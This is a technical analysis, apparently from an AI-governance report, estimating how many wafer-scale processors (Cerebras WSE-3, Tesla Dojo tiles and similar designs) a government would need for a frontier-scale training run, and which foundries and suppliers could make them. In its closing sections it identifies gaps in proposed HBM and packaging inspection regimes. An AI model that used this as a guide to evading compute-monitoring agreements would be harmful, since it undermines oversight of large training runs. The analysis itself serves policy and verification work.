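Training Jais 2, the largest model known to have been trained on wafer-scale processors, took a little under 10²⁴ operations on at most 64 machines. The largest training runs now take about a thousand times as many. The estimate below is our own, calculated from published specifications.

### How large a frontier run is now

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. As of September 2025, nobody was known to have reached 10²⁷ operations. That month, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would do so before June 2027.

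OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, but the press has reported the hardware. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 dense petaflops on 16-bit numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WATOS*, a study of training on wafer-sized chips, credit eight of the later Blackwell Ultra with 40 petaflops, or 5 each. They don't name the number format, but 5 is the rate for 8-bit numbers. If the GPUs ran at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is

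100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁶ operations

A 120-day run would take 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and training in 8-bit numbers could double either figure. So 10²⁷ is a reasonable round estimate for a frontier run in late 2026.

This estimate may soon be too low. Fivefold growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ a year later. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects an upcoming run on 400,000 GPUs, which would take 2.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁷ at the same speed and duration. However, the compute behind the best models has grown more slowly than Epoch AI had expected, according to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

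### About 27,500 wafers

Suppose a government wants 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and its WSE-3s sustain 30 percent of their 15.6 dense petaflops:

wafers = 10²⁷ / (0.3 × 15.6 × 10¹⁵ × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 27,500

The 30 percent is a guess, and a convenient one, because the same figure applies to wafers and GPUs. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Working wafers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 27,500 |
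| CS-4 clock speed (31 dense petaflops per wafer) | 13,700 |
| Pessimistic dense figure for the WSE-3 (12.5 petaflops) | 34,300 |
| Nine months instead of 90 days | 9,200 |
| 10 percent of peak instead of 30 | 82,000 |

These figures count wafers in working machines. If only 40 percent of the wafers that leave the foundry end up in one, as Irrational Analysis estimated in May, the first row would require 69,000 wafers from the foundry.

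Training time is the easiest input for a government to change. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and estimates that beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A government shut out of the monitored supply chain may have no improved chips to wait for, so it has less reason to stop at nine months.

The number of wafers needed is proportional to the number of training operations. By the same arithmetic, 28 WSE-3s, slightly more than one foundry batch, could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues within 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 275 wafers over the same period. The difficulties of scale in the rest of the estimate would therefore hinder violations much more under an agreement that permits models near today's frontier than under one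 that forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations.

A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need more than 13 of the largest clusters that Cerebras advertises, all working on one model. Cerebras is building on a similar scale for inference, under a 750-megawatt contract with OpenAI. If all of that power went to CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, it would run 30,000 wafers. At the CS-4's higher draw, it would run about 17,000. Either fleet would have slightly more computing power than the training run requires.

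### Keeping everything in SRAM

Together, 27,500 wafers hold about 1.2 petabytes of SRAM. To see whether that is enough, take a mixture of experts with one trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active for any one token. It has 100 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers between layers. (Kimi K3 is similar in shape, with 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and 7,168 numbers.)

The training state takes 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB in total. That fills 364 wafers, so the fleet could hold 75 copies of the model and train them in parallel on different text. Total SRAM capacity therefore doesn't rule out the run, and the developer would not need HBM or even much DRAM.

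Whether the wafers could work quickly in that arrangement is a separate question. The natural design is the pipeline Cerebras uses for inference, in which each layer stays in one place. Hall and colleagues say that Cerebras trained moderate-sized networks this way before it developed weight streaming. Activation storage, traffic between wafers and the exchange of gradients could each make this design unworkable at this size.

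**Activations.** If the wafers store only each layer's input and recompute everything else, each layer needs 16 kilobytes per token, or 134 MB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. A pipeline has many sequences in progress at once. Hall and colleagues explain that the first of N stages has to store activations for 2N − 1 pieces of text, while the last stores them for only one. With one layer per stage and one sequence per piece, the first layer stores activations for 199 sequences (27 GB), and all 100 layers together store 1.3 TB. That adds about 30 wafers per copy, for a total of roughly 400 if engineers can even out the load between early and late layers.

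This case needs the least memory. In one run simulated by Wang and colleagues, activations took more than 70 percent of the memory in use, and memory was tight in the early stages but left over in the later ones. Their model had only 30 billion weights, far fewer than our example, so the training state took up a smaller share of the total. If our example kept ten sets of activations per layer instead of one, they would take 13 TB and each copy of the model would need about 670 wafers.

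**Traffic between wafers.** One layer's training state is 160 GB, so it has to be spread over four wafers, and most tokens will then need experts on all four. Each token's 16 kilobytes go out to the three other wafers, and three results come back. The same happens in the backward pass, which makes 12 transfers per token per layer. Two more carry activations and gradients to the neighbouring layers.

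At 30 percent of peak, four wafers would process 3.1 million tokens per second in their layer and need to transfer about 720 GB/s. The four links together carry 600 GB/s, so the network would limit the wafers to about 25 percent of peak, a modest loss.

Xie and colleagues are more pessimistic and think that the 3-microsecond delay between wafers, limited bandwidth, and uneven demand for different experts make it unworkable to split a layer's experts across wafers. Their argument is about inference, where each token has to wait for the one before. In training, the machine can make up for most of the delay by working on other tokens in the meantime. Uneven demand would still slow training, because the whole layer would run only as fast as its busiest wafer, so 25 percent is optimistic.

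**Gradients.** Adding up the gradients from all the copies after each step is the smallest of the three problems. With data-parallel training on GPUs, Hall and colleagues note, each processor sends and receives the full set of gradients once or twice. Here each wafer holds only 1/400 of the weights, so at four bytes per gradient it has 10 GB to exchange, which takes 0.07 to 0.13 seconds.

The pipeline would be easier to build if the wafers kept only the working weights and the gradients, at four to six bytes per weight, and ordinary servers held the high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages. A layer would then take 40 to 60 GB and fit on two wafers, with room for its activations. Traffic would fall to about half of the links' capacity. The servers would need about 12 TB of DRAM in total, spread over many machines to update the weights quickly enough. Nobody has published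 such a design for wafers, but we know of no reason why it couldn't work.

### Streaming the same model

Weight streaming, the method Cerebras supports for large models, does much worse on this example. Each step brings in 2 TB of weights for the forward pass and another 2 TB for the backward pass, which takes 27 seconds at 150 GB/s. This assumes that the wafer returns its gradients as 16-bit numbers. The 32-bit gradients in the original design would lengthen the step to 40 seconds.

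The activations for one token take 1.6 MB across 100 layers, so a wafer has room for about 27,000 tokens. Processing them takes

27,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ / (0.3 × 15.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.5 seconds

The wafer's cores are then idle for about 87 percent of each step. A dense model with 100 billion weights does the same arithmetic per token but has a tenth of the weights to transfer. The transfer takes 2.7 seconds, or 4 seconds with 32-bit gradients, and the computing takes 3.5 seconds, so the two are roughly balanced. Weight streaming therefore suits dense models of about this size, which were at the frontier in 2020.

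On a CS-4 both times halve, so the wafer is idle for the same share of each step.

Recomputing activations helps more. If the wafer keeps them only for every tenth layer and recomputes the others in blocks of ten during the backward pass, about 134,000 tokens fit. The step then needs a third pass of weights, which brings the transfer time to 40 seconds. The arithmetic takes 23 seconds, including a second forward calculation. Offloading activations to servers looks worse. Wang and colleagues simulated a wafer with a 160 GB/s connection to its host, almost the same as a CS-3's, and found that offloading took on average 2.2 times as long as recomputing.

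The next table shows estimates for the whole run under each method. The pipeline rows include a loss of one-sixth for filling and draining the pipeline at each step, assuming each copy processes about 1,000 sequences per step.

| Method for the trillion-weight example | Useful share of peak | WSE-3s for 10²⁷ operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weight streaming | 4% | 213,000 |
| Weight streaming with recomputation | 13% | 64,000 |
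| Pipeline with everything in SRAM | 21% | 39,000 |
| Pipeline with optimizer state in servers | 25% | 33,000 |

Keeping the weights on the wafers is therefore the better plan for a sparse model, by a factor of two to six. However, a developer needs hundreds of wafers to run even one copy of the model this way.

### How much text each step would need

The example model is too small for a run of this size on any hardware. With 100 billion active weights, 10²⁷ operations would use 1.7 quadrillion tokens, about 110 times the 15 trillion that Patel and Singh give for Llama 3. A developer with that much computing power would probably train a larger model, or use much of the power on text the model generates itself.

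Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, a dense model would have about 2.9 trillion weights and be trained on 58 trillion tokens. Its training state would be 46 TB, still a small part of 1.2 petabytes. Real frontier models are sparse, however. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum essay, uses sparsity ratios of 8 for a recent model and 30 for models later in the decade. The ratio appears to be total weights per active weight. With 2.9 trillion active weights, a ratio of 8 would increase the training state to 370 TB, which still fits, but a ratio of 30 would increase it to 1.4 petabytes, which does not. Developers of very sparse models would have to move some of the state into ordinary DRAM.

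Larger models also make the large batch size less of a problem. Under weight streaming, each wafer needs about 31,000 tokens per step to stay busy at 30 percent of peak, whatever the size of the model. For 27,500 wafers, that is about 860 million tokens, or 270 times GPT-3's batch. The dense model would then get only 67,000 weight updates in the whole run, compared with GPT-3's 94,000. Whether it would learn properly with so few is an open question, and its wide layers would make it hard to fit 31,000 tokens on a wafer.

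In a pipeline, the number of tokens processed per step depends on the number of copies of the model. Each copy of the 2.9-trillion-weight model would fill about 1,050 wafers, leaving room for 26 copies. At 1,000 sequences per copy, they would process about 210 million tokens per step and update the weights 270,000 times over the run. That is a large batch, but these figures don't rule it out.

### Extra logic wafers in exchange for HBM

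Gwennap found that the WSE-2 did less arithmetic per watt and per unit of area than leading GPUs, but thought this mattered less than it seemed because memory usually limits large neural networks. The gap matters a lot, though, for a government with a fixed number of operations to perform and a limited supply of wafers.

A training run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 171,000 Blackwell GPUs running at 30 percent of peak. Each GPU contains two dies near the reticle limit, and a wafer has room for about 60 such dies.

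| Hardware | Dense petaflops per wafer | Wafers for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, all 60 dies good | 75 | 5,700 |
| Blackwell, 60 percent of dies good | 45 | 9,500 |
| WSE-3 at CS-3 speed | 15.6 | 27,500 |
| WSE-3 at CS-4 speed | 31 | 13,700 |

Avoiding HBM would take 18,000 to 22,000 extra logic wafers with CS-3s, or 4,000 to 8,000 with CS-4s. It would save the government about 1.4 million HBM stacks (eight per GPU) and the packaging that attaches them.

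The comparison could be worse for wafers than the table shows. The table assumes that wafers and GPUs reach the same share of their peak, but the previous table suggests that wafers would reach a smaller share. Xie and colleagues also list the WSE-3 at 15.6 petaflops for both 8-bit integers and 16-bit numbers, while Blackwell doubles its rate at 8 bits. A developer who could train in 8-bit numbers would gain a factor of two on GPUs and perhaps nothing on wafers.

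The 22,000 extra wafers would cost only $440 million at TSMC's nominal $20,000 each. The complete machines would cost far more, about $12 billion for 27,500 CS-3s at Xie and colleagues' figure of $450,000 in parts each. Excluding the building's own cooling, the wafers would draw about 690 megawatts (570 to 620 with CS-4s), compared with about 330 for the GPUs at Infobae's assumed 140 kilowatts per 72-chip rack. A state that can afford a frontier programme could probably pay for both the machines and the electricity. Foundry capacity would be harder to get, since 27,500 wafers is 1,100 batches from a kind of plant that few countries have.

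### What nobody has demonstrated

A fleet of 27,500 CS-3s has about 900 times the peak arithmetic speed of the 64 CS-2s used in the largest training jobs on record. No developer has published the share of peak speed that even the smaller clusters sustained over a full run. The base case assumes 30 percent, but the share could easily be 15 percent, which would double the number of wafers needed. Hardware specifications can't narrow that range.

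Software is the most likely cause of a shortfall. Cerebras's training system streams weights, and by the estimate above it would leave a sparse frontier model's wafers mostly idle. The pipelines that would do better exist for inference, where they run only the forward pass and don't have to store activations for a backward pass, combine gradients or update weights. They also keep all of a layer's experts on one wafer, but in training, a layer of the example model is too big to fit on one. Settings borrowed from GPUs are also a poor guide. When Wang and colleagues simulated training a 30-billion-weight model on a wafer, using the recommended arrangement from Nvidia's Megatron software, performance fell 80 percent short of the hardware's potential. Their simulated wafer joins separately made dies and has its own DRAM, so the 80 percent figure doesn't apply to a WSE-3, but a WSE-3 would also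 need new software.

If each machine broke down once a year on average, a fleet of 27,500 would lose one about every 19 minutes. Under weight streaming this would be a minor problem, because the servers hold the model and the remaining wafers can carry on with a slightly smaller batch. In the all-SRAM pipeline, a failed wafer loses part of the training state and stops the other 400 or so wafers in its copy of the pipeline. The developer would need to keep spare wafers ready and save the training state often. Saving is quick, since a wafer can send out its entire memory in 0.3 seconds, but replacing a wafer may be slow. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras is still working on making wafers easier to swap in the field and on recovery from errors.

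A government could settle many of these doubts without building the whole fleet, by running one copy of the trillion-weight model on about 400 wafers, or 16 foundry batches. This would test the pipeline, the split layers and the recovery from failures. Only the exchange of gradients between copies would remain untested, and it has the largest margin.

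## Dojo, system-on-wafer packaging and the return of stacked memory

Cerebras avoids HBM by giving half of the wafer to SRAM, and it avoids the interposer by not cutting the wafer up. Most of the WSE-3's weaknesses as a training machine come from those two choices. Tesla tried for a similar result with separate dies in Dojo, a supercomputer meant to train the driving software in its cars. TSMC cut and tested ordinary dies, then joined the good ones on a new wafer-sized carrier to make a system-on-wafer. This solved several of Cerebras's problems, but it needed a specialised packaging line and some HBM.

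### Twenty-five tested dies on a carrier wafer

TSMC made Dojo's processor, the D1, on its seven-nanometre process. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, it measures 645 square millimetres and performs 362 dense teraflops on 16-bit numbers. Twenty-five of them in a five-by-five grid make one training tile, which performs 9 petaflops and has 11 GB of SRAM.

TSMC assembles the tile with a process called InFO_SoW (integrated fan-out, system-on-wafer):

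1. It makes the D1s on ordinary wafers, cuts them apart and tests them.
2. It places 25 good D1s on a carrier wafer, along with 40 I/O dies that move data on and off the tile.
3. It fills the blank areas with dummy dies to keep the assembly uniform, as Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production* describes.
4. It deposits redistribution layers over everything to carry the signals between dies.
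5. Voltage regulators are soldered directly onto the wafer, so power enters from one face and heat leaves through the other, as in a CS-3.

The redistribution layers replace the silicon interposer. Twenty-five D1s cover about 19 reticle fields. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, Tesla had little choice, because in 2021 TSMC's interposers could cover at most three reticle fields and its ordinary fan-out packages two.

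The process still requires a packaging plant that can place 65 dies accurately on one wafer and run fine wiring across all of them. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Day Supercomputer Chip Teaser* gives the capacity of TSMC's InFO_SoW as 7,000 watts, but a finished tile drew about 15,000.

Testing the dies before assembly makes the design practical. At 0.001 defects per square millimetre, about 52 percent of D1-sized dies have no flaw, so 25 untested dies would all be flawless about once in ten million attempts. Testing removes most of that risk, but the tests have to be very good. If each of a tile's 65 dies had a 1 percent chance of passing its tests and then failing on the tile, nearly half of all tiles would contain a bad die. At 0.1 percent, 6 percent would. Tesla's engineers therefore built in some tolerance for faults. Chang, Kurian and colleagues describe the spare parts on each die and the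 routing that can go around a failure in their Hot Chips slides, *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*.

Separate dies also don't have to be identical, so Tesla could dedicate the 40 I/O dies to outside communication. A tile exchanges 36 TB/s with its neighbours (9 TB/s across each edge), which is 240 times the off-wafer bandwidth of a CS-3.

The D1 also does more arithmetic per unit of area than the WSE-3, despite its older process, with 0.56 teraflops per square millimetre against 0.34. A wafer has room for about 83 D1s, which would deliver 30 petaflops if they all worked and 18 if 60 percent did, compared with 15.6 for a WSE-3. By this measure, a government limited to a seven-nanometre foundry would do better with a Dojo-like design than with a monolithic wafer, provided it could also do the packaging.

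### The HBM at the edge of the tile

The D1 chip in Tesla's Dojo has no interface to external memory, but Tesla attached HBM to the system around it. Descriptions of Dojo often say that it used no HBM, which is true only of the chip. SemiWiki's *Tesla Dojo D1 Chip*, for example, lists "no HBM in v1" among the D1's specifications.

Byrne explains in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla at first could not move data fast enough to keep the D1s busy. Its engineers then built a second custom chip, the Dojo Interface Processor, on cards that plug in at the edges of the grid of tiles. Each card has 32 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 800 GB/s, and a 900 GB/s link to the tile. Five cards serve one tile edge and hold 160 GB in total. Chang and colleagues give the bandwidth of those five cards as 4.5 TB/s, which is the capacity of the links, but the HBM can supply only 4 TB/s.

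A tray holds six tiles and, according to xpu.pub, 20 of these cards. A full system has 20 trays:

| | One tile | One tray | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 1 | 6 | 120 |
| Dense petaflops | 9 | 54 | About 1,100 |
| SRAM | 11 GB | 66 GB | 1.3 TB |
| HBM | 107 GB (its share) | 640 GB | 13 TB |

Dojo used its HBM mostly as a staging area. Chang and colleagues say that its programs ran almost entirely from SRAM. The interface cards loaded the model's weights once per training run and divided them among the tiles, so the whole system held a single copy. Just before a layer ran, the tiles copied its weights to one another over their fast links. Each tile then processed its own share of the batch and discarded the extra copies. For some layers, splitting the weights between two tiles and combining the partial results worked better.

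This suited Tesla's models for video and driving, but the SRAM is too small for a large language model. At 16 bytes of training state per weight, a full system's 1.3 TB of SRAM would hold about 80 billion weights, while the HBM would hold 800 billion.

Dojo could have streamed weights from that HBM far more easily than Cerebras does from its servers. A tray's 20 cards supply 16 TB/s. Counting both reads and writes, a tray would need about 4,500 tokens per step to stay busy, compared with 104,000 for a CS-3, which has less than a third of the tray's arithmetic throughput.

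Dojo also needed much less HBM than GPUs do. It had about 12 GB per petaflop, compared with about 115 GB for Nvidia's B300. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, at 30 percent of peak performance, would take about 47,000 Dojo tiles. Those tiles would contain about 140,000 HBM stacks of 36 GB each, a tenth of the 1.4 million in an equivalent fleet of Blackwells.

A government might even manage without those. A server processor with 12 channels of DDR5 reads about 0.6 TB/s, so 27 of them could match the HBM bandwidth of a tray. That would add many servers, but they would be ordinary ones. InFO_SoW would be harder to replace, because every tile needs its own carrier wafer and 47,000 carriers would have to go through a wafer-scale packaging line.

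### Production, shutdown and a different successor

Tesla began deploying Dojo in 2023. Byrne reported that the company planned to reach 100 exaflops by the end of 2024 and to spend more than $1 billion. Clarke reports in *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC* that TSMC, at its North American symposium in spring 2024, called Dojo's training tile the first system-on-wafer in production for next-generation data centres.

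In August 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered Dojo shut down, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort* (2025). Its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving, and about 20 team members had already joined a new company, DensityAI. Musk said Tesla would concentrate on its AI5 and AI6 chips, according to The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*.

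Much of the Dojo expertise went to DensityAI. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* that Ganesh Venkataramanan, a former head of Dojo, founded the company, and that Bill Chang, one of the engineers who presented Dojo at Hot Chips, is its technology chief. Shishuang Sun, whose work at Tesla included chip packaging and the power modules, joined them in July 2026. DensityAI plans to sell data centre chips and systems to carmakers, robotics companies and industrial firms.

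Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Stock Falls Premarket* reports that Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would restart work on the next version, Dojo 3. It appears to be a different machine from earlier versions. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reports that in November Tesla presented a roadmap in which the D3 processor replaces the SRAM-centred design with several chiplets (small dies that share a package) and stacked HBM. Tesla has not published the D3's computing power, memory capacity, manufacturing process or schedule.

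Tesla could still join the logic dies on a wafer and stack HBM on top. IT之家's *特斯拉更新 AI 加速器路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on the roadmap, says a conventional package is more likely, because stacking HBM on a wafer-scale assembly would make it harder to design, cool and manufacture. Tesla listed the original D1 as discontinued. It had gone further than any other company with a system-on-wafer built around SRAM, but it chose HBM for the successor, presumably because 11 GB per tile was no longer enough for the models it wanted to train.

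### TSMC puts HBM on the wafer

TSMC has drawn the same lesson for its other customers. AnandTech's *TSMC's System-on-Wafer Platform Goes 3D* reports that in 2024 the company announced a successor to InFO_SoW that would stack memory or logic on top of the wafer, and that it mostly discussed pairing wafer-scale processors with HBM4. A year later TSMC (2025) presented SoW-X, which builds a wafer-sized system with CoWoS, the packaging it already uses for GPUs. TSMC promised 40 times the computing power of its then-current CoWoS products and scheduled volume production for 2027.

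TSMC (2026) now gives a later date, 2029, for a 40-reticle SoW-X. The change could reflect a delay or a larger version than the one it first planned.

A system of that size would have the equivalent of 64 HBM stacks, according to SemiWiki. With 36 GB stacks, that comes to 2.3 TB, about 52 times the memory of a WSE-3. At HBM4 speeds, the stacks would deliver about 180 TB/s, less than a hundredth of the WSE-3's SRAM bandwidth.

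Ordinary interposers are also getting larger and carrying more HBM. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) describes packages with 12 HBM stacks today, 20 in 2028 and up to 24 by 2029. The 2028 package covers 14 reticle fields, so it has 1.4 stacks per field, compared with 1.6 for SoW-X. SoW-X therefore saves no HBM per field over a GPU package, and an inspector counting stacks would see an order for SoW-X systems as clearly as one for GPUs.

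### Memory against arithmetic on one wafer

Every square millimetre of a wafer that holds HBM is unavailable for processors. Wang and colleagues, whose simulations also informed the estimate of a frontier run, built their software framework, WATOS, to find the best division for training language models. Their simulated wafer measures 198 millimetres on a side and consists of separately tested dies, each with HBM beside it. Wang and colleagues compared four layouts:

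| Layout | Dies | Teraflops per die | HBM per die | HBM bandwidth per die | Link bandwidth per die | Total petaflops | Total HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 512 | 48 GB | 1 TB/s | 4.5 TB/s | 32.8 | 3.1 TB |
| 2 | 56 | 708 | 64 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 4.5 TB/s | 39.6 | 3.6 TB |
| 3 | 56 | 708 | 70 GB | 2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 39.6 | 3.9 TB |
| 4 | 48 | 708 | 96 GB | 2.5 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s | 34.0 | 4.6 TB |

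Each die has a fixed number of connections around its edge, so those used for HBM can't also link it to neighbouring dies. The third layout was consistently the best. The fourth beat the second when the wafer stored all its activations, but lost to it when the wafer recomputed some of them. A designer therefore needs to know how the developer will train before choosing the amount of memory.

On the third layout, the software chosen by WATOS trained models 1.92 times as fast as a group of GPUs assumed to have the same arithmetic throughput, and up to 1.53 times as fast as Cerebras's weight streaming on the same simulated wafer. (The 1.53 figure is an average in the abstract but a maximum in the results section.) The comparison with weight streaming is more useful here because it supports the earlier estimate that large models train better when the weights stay on the wafers.

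The comparison with GPUs is weaker. Wang and colleagues gave the GPUs more memory than the real ones have, but only 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a quarter of the figure they list for the real system. They also credit their larger die with almost twice the arithmetic throughput of Tesla's D1, although the two dies have nearly the same area and use the same seven-nanometre process and clock speed.

The best layout also doesn't seem to fit on the wafer unless the memory goes on top of the processors. The 708-teraflop die seems to be the larger of the two that Wang and colleagues describe, at 643 square millimetres. Fifty-six of these dies cover 36,000 of the wafer's 39,200 square millimetres, which leaves 57 square millimetres per die for memory. One HBM stack takes up roughly twice that area, and holding 70 GB takes two stacks.

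### DRAM bonded to the processor

Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the logic and SRAM wafer of its CS-6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The company described the CS-6 and its predecessor, the CS-5, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The CS-5, due in 2027, will have a new wafer, and Cerebras promises up to 5,000 tokens per second per user on large models and 10,000 on smaller ones. Cerebras did not give a date for the CS-6 or say how the DRAM will be attached.

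A single layer of DRAM covering a whole WSE-3 would hold about 1.1 TB, 26 times as much as the chip's SRAM, if it were as dense as HBM3E. A 12-layer HBM3E stack holds 36 GB, or 3 GB per layer, and each layer covers roughly 120 square millimetres. Each core would have more than a megabyte of DRAM above it, compared with 48 kilobytes of SRAM beside it. The training state of the trillion-weight example, which fills 364 of today's wafers, would fit on about 15 wafers with this DRAM layer. Cerebras also says the processor will become smaller, which could raise output, but TSMC would get two processors from one wafer only if Cerebras roughly halved the area.

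The likely method is hybrid bonding, which Cerebras and Ranovus already intend to use for their wafer of optical links. In its wafer-on-wafer form it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer polishes both wafers until they are almost perfectly flat. Each surface is glass, with tiny copper pads set slightly below it.
2. A machine lines the wafers up and presses them together, and the glass surfaces stick at room temperature.
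3. Heating the pair makes the copper expand, so that opposite pads meet and fuse.

The pads can sit much closer together than solder bumps, so the processor can have a very large number of short connections to its memory.

The process is hard to do over a whole wafer. A speck of dust holds the surfaces apart over an area much wider than itself. Alignment is also difficult, because if one wafer is one degree warmer than the other, it expands enough to put their rims out of line by 0.45 micrometres, which can be a large part of a pad's width.

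Bonding two whole wafers also rules out Tesla's approach of testing first, because every bad patch of DRAM ends up on the processor. Cerebras could switch off the cores underneath, but its 7 percent of spare cores would then have to cover flaws in the logic, the memory and the bond. The manufacturer could instead bond hundreds of small tested DRAM dies, but that would take many more placement steps. With either method, a failure late in the process wastes both the processor and the memory.

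Power and heat are the other difficulty. A WSE-3 already uses one face for power and the other for cooling, so the DRAM has to sit between the wafer and one of them. On the power side, around 25,000 amperes have to pass through the DRAM in copper columns, which take up room. On the cooling side, 25 kilowatts of heat have to pass through it (over 40 at the CS-4's speed), and DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot. Makers of ordinary stacked chips face the same conflict, and many put only cache in the bottom die, as Tom's Hardware notes in its article on TSMC's packaging roadmap.

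Stacking memory would not remove the need for clever software. Wang and colleagues point out that a processor reaches the DRAM directly above it through the bond, but has to cross the grid to reach DRAM above other processors. They expect stacked memory to ease the competition for area but not to solve the other problems of training on a wafer.

### Wafers for the answer, GPUs for the prompt

Cerebras can add memory and arithmetic more quickly by putting its wafers next to machines that have HBM. In its cloud service, AMD's GPUs process the user's prompt and build the KV cache, then send the cache to the wafers, which generate the answer.

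The slow link to the wafer is adequate for this. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, a prompt of 256,000 tokens produces 147 MB of cache for each wafer that holds a full-attention layer. That takes half a millisecond to arrive over a CS-4's link. The other layers need only small records.

The division suits both machines because arithmetic limits how fast a prompt can be read, while memory bandwidth limits how fast an answer can be written. An operator avoiding HBM could have the wafers read the prompts too, but would need more of them. The arrangement is a discouraging sign for training on wafers, because training resembles reading a prompt, and Cerebras itself now gives that kind of work to GPUs.

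### Which suppliers each design needs

| Design | HBM | Advanced packaging or bonding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 and CS-4 | None | Some wiring layers from ASE, no CoWoS | In use |
| Wafers paired with GPUs | In the GPUs | CoWoS or similar, for the GPUs | In use |
| Dojo tile | On the edge cards | InFO_SoW for every tile, and fine wiring for the HBM on the cards | Discontinued |
| Dojo D3 | In the package | Interposer-style and 3D packaging | In development |
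| SoW-X | On the wafer | CoWoS at wafer size | Expected in 2029 |
| Wang and colleagues' wafer | On the wafer | Wafer-scale packaging | Simulated only |
| CS-5 | None announced | Probably as for the WSE-3 | Due in 2027 |
| CS-6 | None announced, but stacked DRAM | 3D stacking, probably hybrid bonding | After the CS-5 |

Checks on both HBM plants and advanced packaging lines would catch all of these designs except the WSE-3, the CS-4, probably the CS-5, and perhaps the CS-6. Most designers are returning to the monitored suppliers because they need the memory, so the design for inspectors to worry about in the next few years is the existing Cerebras wafer, which avoids both HBM and advanced packaging.

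The CS-6 could open a second gap. Its memory would be DRAM bonded to the processor, so it might never exist as an HBM stack or pass through a stacking line. Any maker of good DRAM could in principle supply it, including companies that cannot yet make competitive HBM. An agreement that listed HBM by name would not cover such a wafer. One that covered packaging and assembly in general, as the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues does, could still apply at the bonding step, provided inspectors treated a bonding line inside a logic or memory factory as packaging.

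## Which foundries could make a wafer-scale processor, and which rules already apply

TSMC has made every Cerebras processor, and it also made the tiles for Tesla's Dojo. A government that wants wafer-scale processors outside a monitored supply chain has to order them from TSMC without arousing suspicion or find another manufacturer, and few others have suitable factories. American export rules already require foundries to ask who is ordering such a chip, although officials wrote them with much smaller chips in mind.

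### What a maker needs

| Requirement | Who has it | What a newcomer would face |
|---|---|---|
| A logic line at seven nanometres or finer | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | Years of construction, and controls on the tools |
| Wiring across the scribe lines | Whichever foundry prints the wafer | An exception to the foundry's normal design rules |
| Spare cores and switchable links | The chip's designer | Nobody can add them after the design is finished |
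| Power modules | Vicor, for Cerebras | A custom part that costs nearly as much as the wafer |
| Cold plate, connector and assembly machines | Cerebras | Years of trial and error |

A foundry can't make a wafer-scale processor without knowing what it is. Wafers are normally cut into chips along the scribe lines, so a customer who wants wires there doesn't intend to cut the wafer, and the foundry's engineers have to work closely with the designer on those wires. Buyers have misled foundries about the performance of ordinary chips, but hiding the purpose of a wafer-scale processor would be much harder.

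Cerebras couldn't easily leave TSMC. A chip designer has to rework a design for each foundry's process, and Cerebras took two to three years for each new generation even while staying with TSMC. It also has little time to spare, because OpenAI can cancel part or all of its contract if capacity arrives late, according to the Cerebras prospectus. A government with its own design could choose any foundry, but it would start without the four years of work that Cerebras needed before its first delivery.

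### Foundries other than TSMC

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel run large production lines at roughly five nanometres or finer. Both sell advanced packaging, so they probably have the skills to make a wafer-scale processor, though neither has announced one. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would put inspectors in their plants too.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes seven-nanometre chips, including AI processors for Huawei. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times with older equipment, which adds cost and defects. The WSE-2, which TSMC made on a seven-nanometre process, is a rough guide to what SMIC might achieve. The table assumes 90 days at 30 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier estimate of a frontier run.

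| | WSE-2 (7 nm) | WSE-3 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| Dense petaflops | 7.5 | 15.6 |
| Kilowatts per dense petaflop | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Wafers for 10²⁷ operations | 57,000 | 27,500 |
| Power for that run | 1,300 MW | 690 MW |
| Wafers for 10²⁴ operations | 57 | 28 |

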